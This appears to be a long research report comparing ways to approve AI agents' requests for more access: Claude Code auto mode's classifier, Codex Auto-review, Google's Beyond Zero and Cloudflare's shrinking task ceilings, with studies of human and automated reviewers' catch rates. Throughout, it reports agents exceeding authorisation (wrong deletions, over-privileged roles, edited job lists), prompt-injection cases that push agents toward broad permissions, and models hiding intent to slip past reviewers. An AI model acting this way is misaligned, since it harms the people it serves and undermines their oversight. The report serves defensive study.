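Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks in its current documentation. Claude Code first applies any rules the customer has written to allow an action, refuse it or ask a person. It then allows most reading, and most edits in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. Auto mode also suspends broad exceptions such as the one for Python, because they would let the agent avoid the classifier.

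Anthropic gives its classifier little information. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, such as the text of a web page. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because attackers hide instructions in them. The current version also shows the classifier the project's standing instructions, and omits simple searches and file reads from the actions it shows.

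In the checkout example, Claude Code's classifier would receive a command to change the shop's bank details, with no user message asking for the change. It would not receive the planted text about a backup bank address. Codex's reviewer might receive that text among the tool results, and would then have to treat it as having no authority.

In the honest repair, Claude Code's classifier would see a command that sets the payment timeout to 3,000 milliseconds, but not the logs or the earlier configuration that justify the number. Codex's reviewer could see both. Anthropic's classifier depends less on what the agent has read, but it has less information for judging the command.

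A customer can recover some of the missing information by attaching a note to a tool's result. The classifier treats the note as coming from the surrounding software rather than the agent. The shop could use such a note to supply the old timeout directly from the configuration store. This would follow Parkinson and colleagues' advice to rely on facts that the access system holds. Similarly, before a command that might discard a developer's work, Claude Code already checks for unsaved changes itself and passes the result to the classifier.

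The classifier works in two stages to save time. A fast first pass answers yes or no and is instructed to block an action if in doubt. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones, but also a few dangerous ones.

Customers write the classifier's rules in ordinary sentences. Anthropic separates hard rules, which nothing said in the conversation can override, from soft rules, which a listed exception or a clear request from the user can override. The request has to name the specific action, so "Clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

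A developer's personal exception can override a soft rule set by the organisation. For a firm limit, Anthropic tells administrators to use an ordinary "deny" rule, which applies before the request reaches the classifier. An "ask" rule similarly forces a person to decide, but it matches the text of a command, so a differently worded command with the same effect may not trigger it.

A blocked agent gets the reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The total covers the whole session, so occasional blocks eventually bring in a person, whereas they might never do so under Codex's rolling count.

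None of this helps much if nobody is there to answer the prompt. Anthropic originally said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, unless the customer has connected a tool that can answer the prompt. A customer that wanted the agent to wake an engineer at that point would have to set that up itself.

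### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a company-wide access system. Google's earlier model, BeyondCorp, checks a caller's identity and device before granting access to an application. Beyond Zero would check each action on each piece of data, whether a person or an agent takes it. Access would widen or narrow to fit the current work, without a separate grant for every task.

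Fixed rules, which the paper calls the floor, set the minimum level of security for everyone. The reasoning engine sits above them and is a group of AI systems that assess whether an action is safe, based on what the company knows about the person, the agent and the data. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge. For now, the engine mainly adds obstacles when something looks risky. Valente and Zalewski expect later versions to remove some obstacles too, for example by not asking for a security key when someone logs in at the usual time and place.

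Google's agents take too many actions for a model to analyze each one at length, so the system does much of its reasoning in advance. AI models read staff records, work assignments and documents, and turn them into labels such as "highly confidential". When somebody opens a document, a fast rule compares the labels. A slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions and can intervene a few minutes later.

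A challenge is a request for more information before the system decides. The person might have to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A containment removes some or all of a person's existing access because the system has flagged them as possibly dangerous. The person can end some containments by passing a challenge, but others last until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the employee and their manager. In temporary elevation terms, a challenge comes before approval and a containment is a form of revocation.

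In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this because the agent and the employee directing it both have valid identities. Beyond Zero would detect that the employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and that a rule requires a relevant work assignment for documents this sensitive. The employee would have to confirm that he wanted the agent to open the document and then get approval from the team that owns it. If he failed either step, and the slower analysis found signs that he had been copying data out of the company, the system would contain him, usually without consulting a person.

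In the imagined SalesGenie case, the automated reviewer calls on people rather than replacing them. If the checkout repair triggered the same two challenges, the shop would have to wake someone for each. The design would save time only on requests that the reviewer approved without a challenge.

*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved Google's detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and points out that Google has not built all the components. InfoQ also reports a more basic objection, that access control should give the same answer every time and AI models may not. Inconsistent decisions would be harder for companies to predict, test and audit.

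Google's fixed rules partly meet this objection, since they hold even when the reasoning engine makes a mistake. The fast comparison of labels is also predictable. But a model assigns many of those labels, and if it marks the strategy document as an ordinary sales report, a rule that works correctly will still let SalesGenie read it.

### From coding tools to production access

The designs in everyday use protect developers' work, and those for whole companies or for production systems are less finished.

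| Design | Status in late 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | In use, but the customer has to turn it on | A coding agent's actions outside its sandbox |
| Claude Code auto mode | In use, and the default for interactive sessions | A coding agent's actions that fixed rules do not settle |
| Beyond Zero | Prototypes and early deployments inside Google | Actions on company data by people and agents |
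| Guard for Azure SRE Agent | In development at Microsoft | Changes to production systems by an operations agent |

OpenAI is the more cautious of the two companies with a finished product. Its Chinese-language guide, *权限* ("Permissions"), tells users to start most tasks in the mode that prompts them for approval.

Automated approval has also reached code review, where a second developer normally checks a change before it joins the shared program. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used AI programming toolkit, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers. The tool is modelled on one at Meta that accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. People still handle the risky changes. This use is closer to production, because accepted code may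 soon run there, but the reviewer only approves code changes and doesn't give anyone access to a live system.

The coding reviewers also make a narrower decision than an access system does. They decide whether a command may run, and the command may then use any credentials it finds on the developer's machine. If she has logged in to the shop's cloud as an administrator, the command could act there with all her rights. The approval therefore works like on-behalf-of access for one command. One feature of Claude Code is closer to a proper grant. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the agent requests specific sites, and the classifier's approval opens them for that command alone.

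Claude Code's default rules would block an operations agent almost at once, because they prevent it from releasing to production, changing shared infrastructure or granting access rights unless a user has asked for the specific action. At 02:10, the conversation contains an alert and a ticket but no user. The shop would have to consent in advance, perhaps with a rule that the agent may restore any checkout setting to its value in the previous release. A person would then have made the general decision, and the classifier would judge whether that night's repair fitted it.

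A Google Cloud customer who names an agent as the approver of production access has to supply that agent. The customer cannot assume that a reviewer tested on coding sessions will judge requests for access to payment systems equally well.

### Limits that the makers acknowledge

Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect this type of reviewer to ever provide firm guarantees. They hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees, and call Auto-review a compromise for now.

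OpenAI also says that its automated reviewer is no defence against a model that is strategically hiding its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. OpenAI would need other methods to catch it, such as monitoring the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic is a little more hopeful about its own classifier. Because the classifier judges the agent's actions and ignores its explanations, it could stop a model with a concealed motive if the action itself broke a rule. That would work for a command that deletes a database, but many harmful changes to a production system look ordinary. A command that cuts the payment timeout from 3,000 milliseconds to 30 closely resembles the one that repairs it.

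Anthropic says that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. The company does not consider the classifier a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August 2026, it still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A shop that followed this advice would wake an engineer before letting the agent change the payment timeout.

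## The view that an agent's rights should never grow during a task

The two previous views differ over who should answer an agent's request for more rights. Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposed in August 2026 that the agent should not be able to make the request at all. In its design, an agent starts each task with a set of rights that can shrink but never grow. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, contrasts this with efforts to make each access decision smarter. Cloudflare would give the agent less power, so that there is less to decide. The design could work alongside Google's Beyond Zero, whose automated reviewers would then have a much smaller set of possible actions to judge.

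Cloudflare has published an architecture and a worked example, but no measurements. Some researchers have proposed similar rules. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's stated purpose into a policy that can only narrow what the agent may already do. If the record of that purpose is missing or out of date, the system refuses the action or asks for clarification instead of falling back on the agent's ordinary rights. Such work is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found that only 72 dealt with authority and that almost none offered a way to withdraw permissions while an agent is working.

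### How the ceiling is fixed

Cloudflare treats each run of an agent as a separate agent. If the online shop's operations agent investigates the checkout at 02:04 and a slow search page at 05:00, those are two tasks with separate rights, even though the same program does both. Helper agents that a run starts belong to the same task and share its limits.

A task template lists what one kind of task may do. In Silverlock's example, a reconciliation task may read three named tables and post to one channel. A company writes one template for each kind of task and uses it for every run.

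When a task starts, the access system takes the rights in the template and removes any that the agent service or the person behind the task lacks. It then applies the policies of whoever owns the data and systems involved. The result is the task's ceiling, and the system refuses any request that exceeds it. For a task that diagnoses checkout failures for the payments team, the calculation might look like this:

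| Right | In the template | Held by the agent service and the payments team | Allowed by the owner's policy | In the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payment settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read stored card numbers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change the payment timeout | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Whoever wrote this template was careless to include card numbers, but the owner's policy prevents the agent from accessing them. An agent running this task for the payments team cannot change the timeout, even though the team can.

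The agent may ask for less than the ceiling allows. Its credential expires with the task, and renewing the credential cannot add rights.

### How reading can reduce an agent's rights

Cloudflare calls its mechanism for removing rights the Trust Ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. A policy lists events, such as reading protected data, and the rights the agent loses when each one happens. The main purpose is to stop an agent that has read sensitive data from sending it out.

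Silverlock illustrates this with a finance agent that runs every night. It collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. Its ceiling also lets it open a support case with the processor. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the model and closes the routes to the processor and its support desk. The agent receives the report only after every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change.

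The agent then reads a ledger entry containing an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to obey, but the system refuses, even though the task began with the right to open support cases. The agent can't hide the history in its summary either, because the summary has a fixed form that allows a status and some totals but no free text. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still escape through a compromised destination that the policy allows, a form that permits too much, or a route that the system does not control.

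An agent might try to recover lost rights through a helper. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a way to prevent this by deriving the helper's credential from the agent's own and adding restrictions. A cryptographic chain links the restrictions, so removing one makes the credential invalid.

Closing a route for the rest of the task also blocks harmless messages. *Agenra* (2026) describes a more precise method that attaches a confidentiality label to each piece of data. The label carries over when data is copied or combined, and only a trusted step can lower it. An agent that had read a secret report could still send unrelated public text. But the guarantee holds only if the software tracks every dependency between pieces of data, which is difficult once a language model has read both the secret report and the public text and written a new one.

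### Why an agent should not negotiate for its own rights

An operations agent usually asks for more rights near the end of an investigation, after it has read logs where an attacker may have planted text to influence it. Even a file name can contain an instruction. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever requests a file from cloud storage chooses the name in the request, and the provider copies that name unchanged into the log.

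*From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this kind of influence on Codex and Claude Code. In 58% of cases, material planted in a code project led the agents to propose dangerously broad, lasting permissions during an ordinary task that made the proposals look reasonable. The researchers did not measure how often people would have approved, but when they assumed approval, the attack reached its goal without another prompt in 47 of 58 cases. A careful approver might have stopped many of these, but under Cloudflare's design there would have been no proposal to approve.

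*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains why an agent's account of its needs is poor evidence. If an access system grants whatever an agent claims to need, anyone who can alter the agent's memory or plan can also alter its rights. A good track record does not solve this, because it may show that the agent uses its rights effectively but not that it resists planted instructions, and the agent may have produced much of the evidence itself.

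Cloudflare therefore asks for people's judgement mainly when they write or change a template, before the agent has read anything. A person may also have to approve a high-risk action that is already within the ceiling. But nobody can restore rights that the ratchet has removed from a running task. An engineer whom the agent has convinced, or who is in a hurry, would have to start another task.

### The checkout repair as two tasks

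At 02:04, the alert starts a diagnostic task with the permission ceiling in the table above. By 02:10, the agent has found that the payment timeout is set incorrectly, but it cannot ask for write access. It fills in a fixed form with the setting's name, its current and proposed values, and the release responsible, and then the task ends.

The on-call engineer reads the form and starts a repair task at 02:12. The task's template allows the agent to restore one checkout setting to its value in the previous release and to watch the failure rate. The new run starts without the old run's memory and cannot read the customer logs. Under Cloudflare's rules, the old restrictions would apply to the new run if it received any protected data, unless an authorized step had classified that data as less sensitive. Classifying the form this way should be easy because it contains only a few technical values.

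Suppose the diagnostic agent believes the planted message about a backup bank address. The form has no field for a bank address, and the shop has no template that lets an agent change one. A box for general notes would weaken this protection, because the diagnostic agent could copy the message into it for the repair agent to read. Parkinson and colleagues similarly warn that a new session is not enough if it takes in the same material again.

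The form could still contain a wrong diagnosis. If an attacker faked the monitoring data, the agent might blame a setting that was working properly. The repair template limits the damage, since the worst the second agent can do is restore an old value.

This separation is awkward when a repair only partly works. If restoring the timeout fixes half the failures, the repair agent cannot search the logs for the cause of the rest. The shop must end that task and start another diagnosis task, and a complicated outage might need several rounds of diagnosis and repair.

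### How this differs from temporary elevation

When the agent is honest, the two approaches look very similar. In both, the agent identifies the fault, the same engineer agrees to the repair, and an agent receives write access to one setting at about 02:12. A company could follow Cloudflare's rule in name only by ending a task whenever the agent requested more rights and starting a new one that included them.

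The main difference is what the agent with write access has read. Temporary elevation gives write access to the agent that has just spent six minutes reading logs, while Cloudflare's design gives it to a new run that has seen only the form and the old configuration. Cloudflare's design loses this advantage if the company copies the whole earlier conversation into the new task.

Listing the possible rights in advance is less distinctive, since Google Cloud's entitlements already do this for temporary elevation. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system for coding agents in which an agent can ask to use an extension that someone wrote beforehand but cannot invent a new one. A narrow list of possible grants would stop the checkout agent from gaining access to the bank details under either approach.

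Who starts the second task also matters. Cloudflare lets schedules and events start tasks, and Silverlock does not specify whether an agent's own finding may count as an event. If it may, the diagnostic agent can trigger any repair that has a template, which is close to granting its own request in two steps. Parkinson and colleagues' design avoids this by creating a session only when an owner starts a task. Under that rule, the shop would have to wake somebody, as it would under the view that a person should approve every elevation, but the engineer would at least be choosing a known repair instead of judging a permission the agent had worded.

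### When nobody foresaw the need

Fixing an outage often requires access that nobody planned for. Santos-Grueiro's experiments give an idea of how much a narrow, fixed set of rights can limit an agent. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents with such rights succeeded 21% of the time. With prewritten temporary extensions, they succeeded 87% of the time and always stayed within the task's scope. A broader fixed list raised success to 97%, but about 8% of runs went out of scope.

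The first figure probably overstates how much Cloudflare's approach hinders agents, because a blocked agent in the experiment could not hand its work to a second task. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of work. On 14 other tasks, which surrounded a legitimate goal with hostile or irrelevant material, the agents with narrow fixed rights succeeded 94% of the time.

Software is not yet good at predicting which permissions a task will need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, two models read descriptions of 100 office tasks and chose permissions for each. One left out a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and included an unnecessary one in 23%. For the other, the figures were 11% and 42%. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* reports both errors on 120 command-line tasks, and letting the models reason for longer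 did not fix them. Models did better when they first listed everything the task might use and then checked each item separately.

Those tasks came with a description of the work. An incident may begin with just an alert that payments are failing, and the fix could be a restart or a new setting. But diagnosis mostly requires reading, and many repairs are familiar, such as restarting a program, undoing a release, restoring a setting or adding servers. The shop could write a template for each of these and leave unfamiliar repairs to its engineers.

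It might instead write one template called "fix the checkout", with write access to the whole service. Silverlock admits that policy writers may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These workflows are automated jobs whose permissions a project can set in advance, much like a template.

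A broad template would be worse than temporary elevation in one important respect, because the agent would have write access from 02:04, while it was reading text from strangers. Temporary elevation would withhold that access until 02:12 and then grant it for only a single value. The ratchet could remove write access when the agent opened the logs, but then the agent could not make the repair it had worked out.

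Cloudflare's remedy is to review each template against the records of past runs. If a right goes unused in many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If work repeatedly fails when access is refused, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support that access, the system proposes adding it. The policy owner decides, and an approved change applies only to future tasks. If it applied to the current task, a misled agent could gain rights by failing often enough. A later review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

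This should work well for a job that runs every night, but outages provide much less evidence. The shop might need to restore a payment timeout only once in two years, so the right to do it would look unused and the system might propose removing it. Silverlock recognises that an unused right may be needed for a rare recovery, so the policy owner has to rely on judgement in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

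Zhang and Zhang suggest a compromise that would avoid the second task in some incidents. The user sets a ceiling at the start, but some rights within it stay inactive until specified evidence appears. This gives more protection than the ceiling alone only if the evidence comes from a source the agent cannot influence. In the checkout case, the access system could check for itself that the 01:52 release changed the timeout and that failures began in the same minute, then activate write access to the timeout. The agent that had read the logs would still use that access, and somebody would still have had to include the timeout in the ceiling before the outage.

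## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous requests

An approval step protects a system only if the approver notices the dangerous requests among the harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Judging an approver requires both rates, because someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Most measurements so far concern coding agents, and many come from the companies that sell those agents.

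### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and its classifier in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

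The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

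Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not most of the misses, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or did not much care what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. An engineer at the online shop has more reason to care, but the experiment did not measure how much difference that makes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

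Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment. Separately, it had a model grade real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, manual approval did worse, as in the experiment, even though these developers had their own projects at stake.

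### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users miss dangerous requests, because if 97 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

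The contrast with plans is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. That figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous requests, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. A request for write access to the checkout's payment timeout is more like a plan, because it comes once in an investigation and explains what the agent wants to do.

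For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People checked an agent more or less closely depending on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how pressed for time they were and what the consequences could be. The researchers warn that people may keep approving requests because they are tired, and that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

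Writing rules in advance, which might reduce fatigue, did not work well in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

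People who wrote rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 themselves. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but fewer prompts did not make their answers more careful. A company whose rule for every production change is "ask the engineer on call" likewise postpones the decision until someone requests the change.

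### The makers' figures for automated reviewers

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests it handled. OpenAI does not say how many of the 720 were dangerous, so these figures do not show how accurate the reviewer is.

To measure accuracy, OpenAI built synthetic cases.

| Synthetic cases | Caught by OpenAI's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
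| Prompt injection aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection of all kinds, including destructive deletion and tampering with data | 90.2% |
| Difficult sessions from a monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |

The lower figure for prompt injection appears only in a footnote, where OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be right, but owners of production systems worry most about deletion and tampering. In the last row, the reviewer gets credit for refusing any one action in a session, which is easier than refusing the one that should be refused.

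In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its own employees' sessions, which somebody had refused at the time or flagged later. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Using the fast first stage alone would have reduced the share of overeager actions missed to 6.6%, but increased the share of ordinary actions blocked to 8.5%.

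In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. An access system faces the same difficulty when it must decide whether an incident ticket about failing payments authorises a particular change to the payment settings.

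Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review.

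Auto mode deserves less credit for the second result than it might seem, because the same Claude models gave in only 0.09% of the time with no reviewer, leaving the classifier almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's model gave in 19.03% of the time with full access, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

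### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they identified the target. For instance, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only that user's job, but colleagues' jobs with almost identical names sit next to it.

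Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits in the project folder, which auto mode does not review. The test kept its list of jobs and stored files in that folder, so when Claude could not find the usual command, it edited the list. A real storage service does not normally work this way, so the simulation exaggerates the gap. The gap would still matter to a company that runs its production systems from configuration files, as many do.

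The classifier also made many errors on the actions it did see, missing 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). A reviewer needs to see who owns each job to tell the user's from a colleague's, but the owner's name is in the tool results, which Anthropic's classifier does not receive. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier judged actions by their scale instead, treating commands that named many targets as suspicious and precise deletions of the wrong thing as routine.

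The two samples also differ. Anthropic's 52 actions were all conspicuous enough for somebody to notice, so its sample leaves out mistakes that nobody caught. Ji and colleagues instead deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They take their result to show how much the workload matters, not to refute the 17%. Their test covered one model in one month, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The 70.3% is probably more relevant to an operations agent, because much of its job is choosing the right server or setting among several similar ones.

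With auto mode, Claude safely completed 59.4% of restart tasks, up from 43.8%. Across all four kinds of work, the share rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

The number of dangerous requests also depends on how people phrase the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 operations instructions, most of them vague in some respect, with all confirmation switched off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Vagueness about the target was the most harmful, and hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system barely made the agents more cautious. Tickets that name the exact service and setting would therefore prevent many bad requests from reaching an approver.

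### What an approver should see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file damage and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before the approval decision. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then gives an automated reviewer a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

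Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With Claude Code's own review process, running on an OpenAI model, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Replacing that process with Caper, on the same model, reduced the figure to 6.9%. Each task also had a harmless twin with an identical command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins when it worked without the report of effects, and 1% when it had the report. A stricter reviewer could not have achieved this, because the two commands were identical.

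Wu and colleagues designed this test around the weakness that Caper addresses. On a broader set of tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10%. A trial run also cannot undo anything that reaches the outside world, so Caper cuts off the network. For the checkout repair, a trial on a copy of the configuration would confirm that the command changes one value and leaves the bank details unchanged, but it could not show that payments recover, because the copy does not include the bank.

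*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's own description of the action and 98% when they saw the system's record of it. The models also refused more harmless requests when they saw the system's record.

Some requests are dangerous only because of what came before them. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine by itself because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how to present such requests. Eighty volunteers, divided among four versions of the approval screen, made 960 decisions,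 half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

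Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment. The sample is too small to be sure, and the plausible range ran from a benefit of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the consequence statement.

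For the shop, a good approval screen would add a note to the agent's request that the change restores the previous release's payment timeout and alters no other setting. The note would also include that the agent can undo the change, since Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clear. On the request to change the bank details, a note that the new address first appeared in a customer's name at 02:08 would be enough to alert an engineer, even at that hour.

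### Ten dangerous requests among 10,000

The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical company whose agents make 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. It is only an illustration, because the rates come from tests with different people, commands and dangers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| People answering coding prompts | 1 | About 300 |
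| Claude Code's classifier, at Anthropic's rates | 9 | About 40 |
| Codex's reviewer, at OpenAI's rates | 9 | About 90 |
| Claude Code's classifier, at the rates for ambiguous operations work | 3 | About 3,200 |
| People who see a statement of the combined effect | 8 | About 1,400 |

The 300 in the first row is based on the assumption that people refuse 3% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do. The 90 in the third row is based on a result from Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. I assumed that those requests were harmless.

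Because dangerous requests are rare, even a good reviewer is usually wrong when it refuses a request. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier refuses about 49 requests, about 9 of which are dangerous. Wrong refusals are tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the work, as coding agents often can. They do more harm when the refused request is the only way to fix an outage.

The last row gives the most optimistic estimate for human reviewers. At 33 seconds each, reading 10,000 requests would take 92 hours, and nobody would stay as attentive for that long as a volunteer in a 20-minute session. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they also learned that danger was common. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. In this example only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a rate closer to what Anthropic's testers faced.

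A company could have a person review only the classifier's 49 refusals. That would take under half an hour, and nearly one in five would be dangerous, which should keep the person alert. At the volunteers' rates, the person would release about 34 of the 40 harmless requests, which would give the shop back most of its blocked repairs, but would also wrongly release about 2 of the 9 dangerous ones. The tenth dangerous request, which the classifier approved, would have run without any person seeing it.

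### Requests for production rights

None of these experiments involved an on-call engineer deciding whether to grant an agent more rights on a live system. The people were paid testers, volunteers and members of the public, and most of the automated reviewers judged single commands, which is a narrower decision than whether to grant more rights.

Engineers might do better than 13.6% because they know the system, their names go on the record, and they may see a few requests a week instead of fifty in an afternoon. A well-designed request also gives them far more information than a bare command. But the request may arrive at two in the morning while the shop is losing sales, and an engineer who has never seen a bad request has little reason to expect one. The net effect of these conditions is unknown.

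The evidence on automated reviewers has the same gap. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the cases for most of the favourable results, and Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention. The worst result came from researchers with no product to sell, who had designed their test to be difficult. Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but in its own experiment people seem to be much weaker reviewers than the automated ones.

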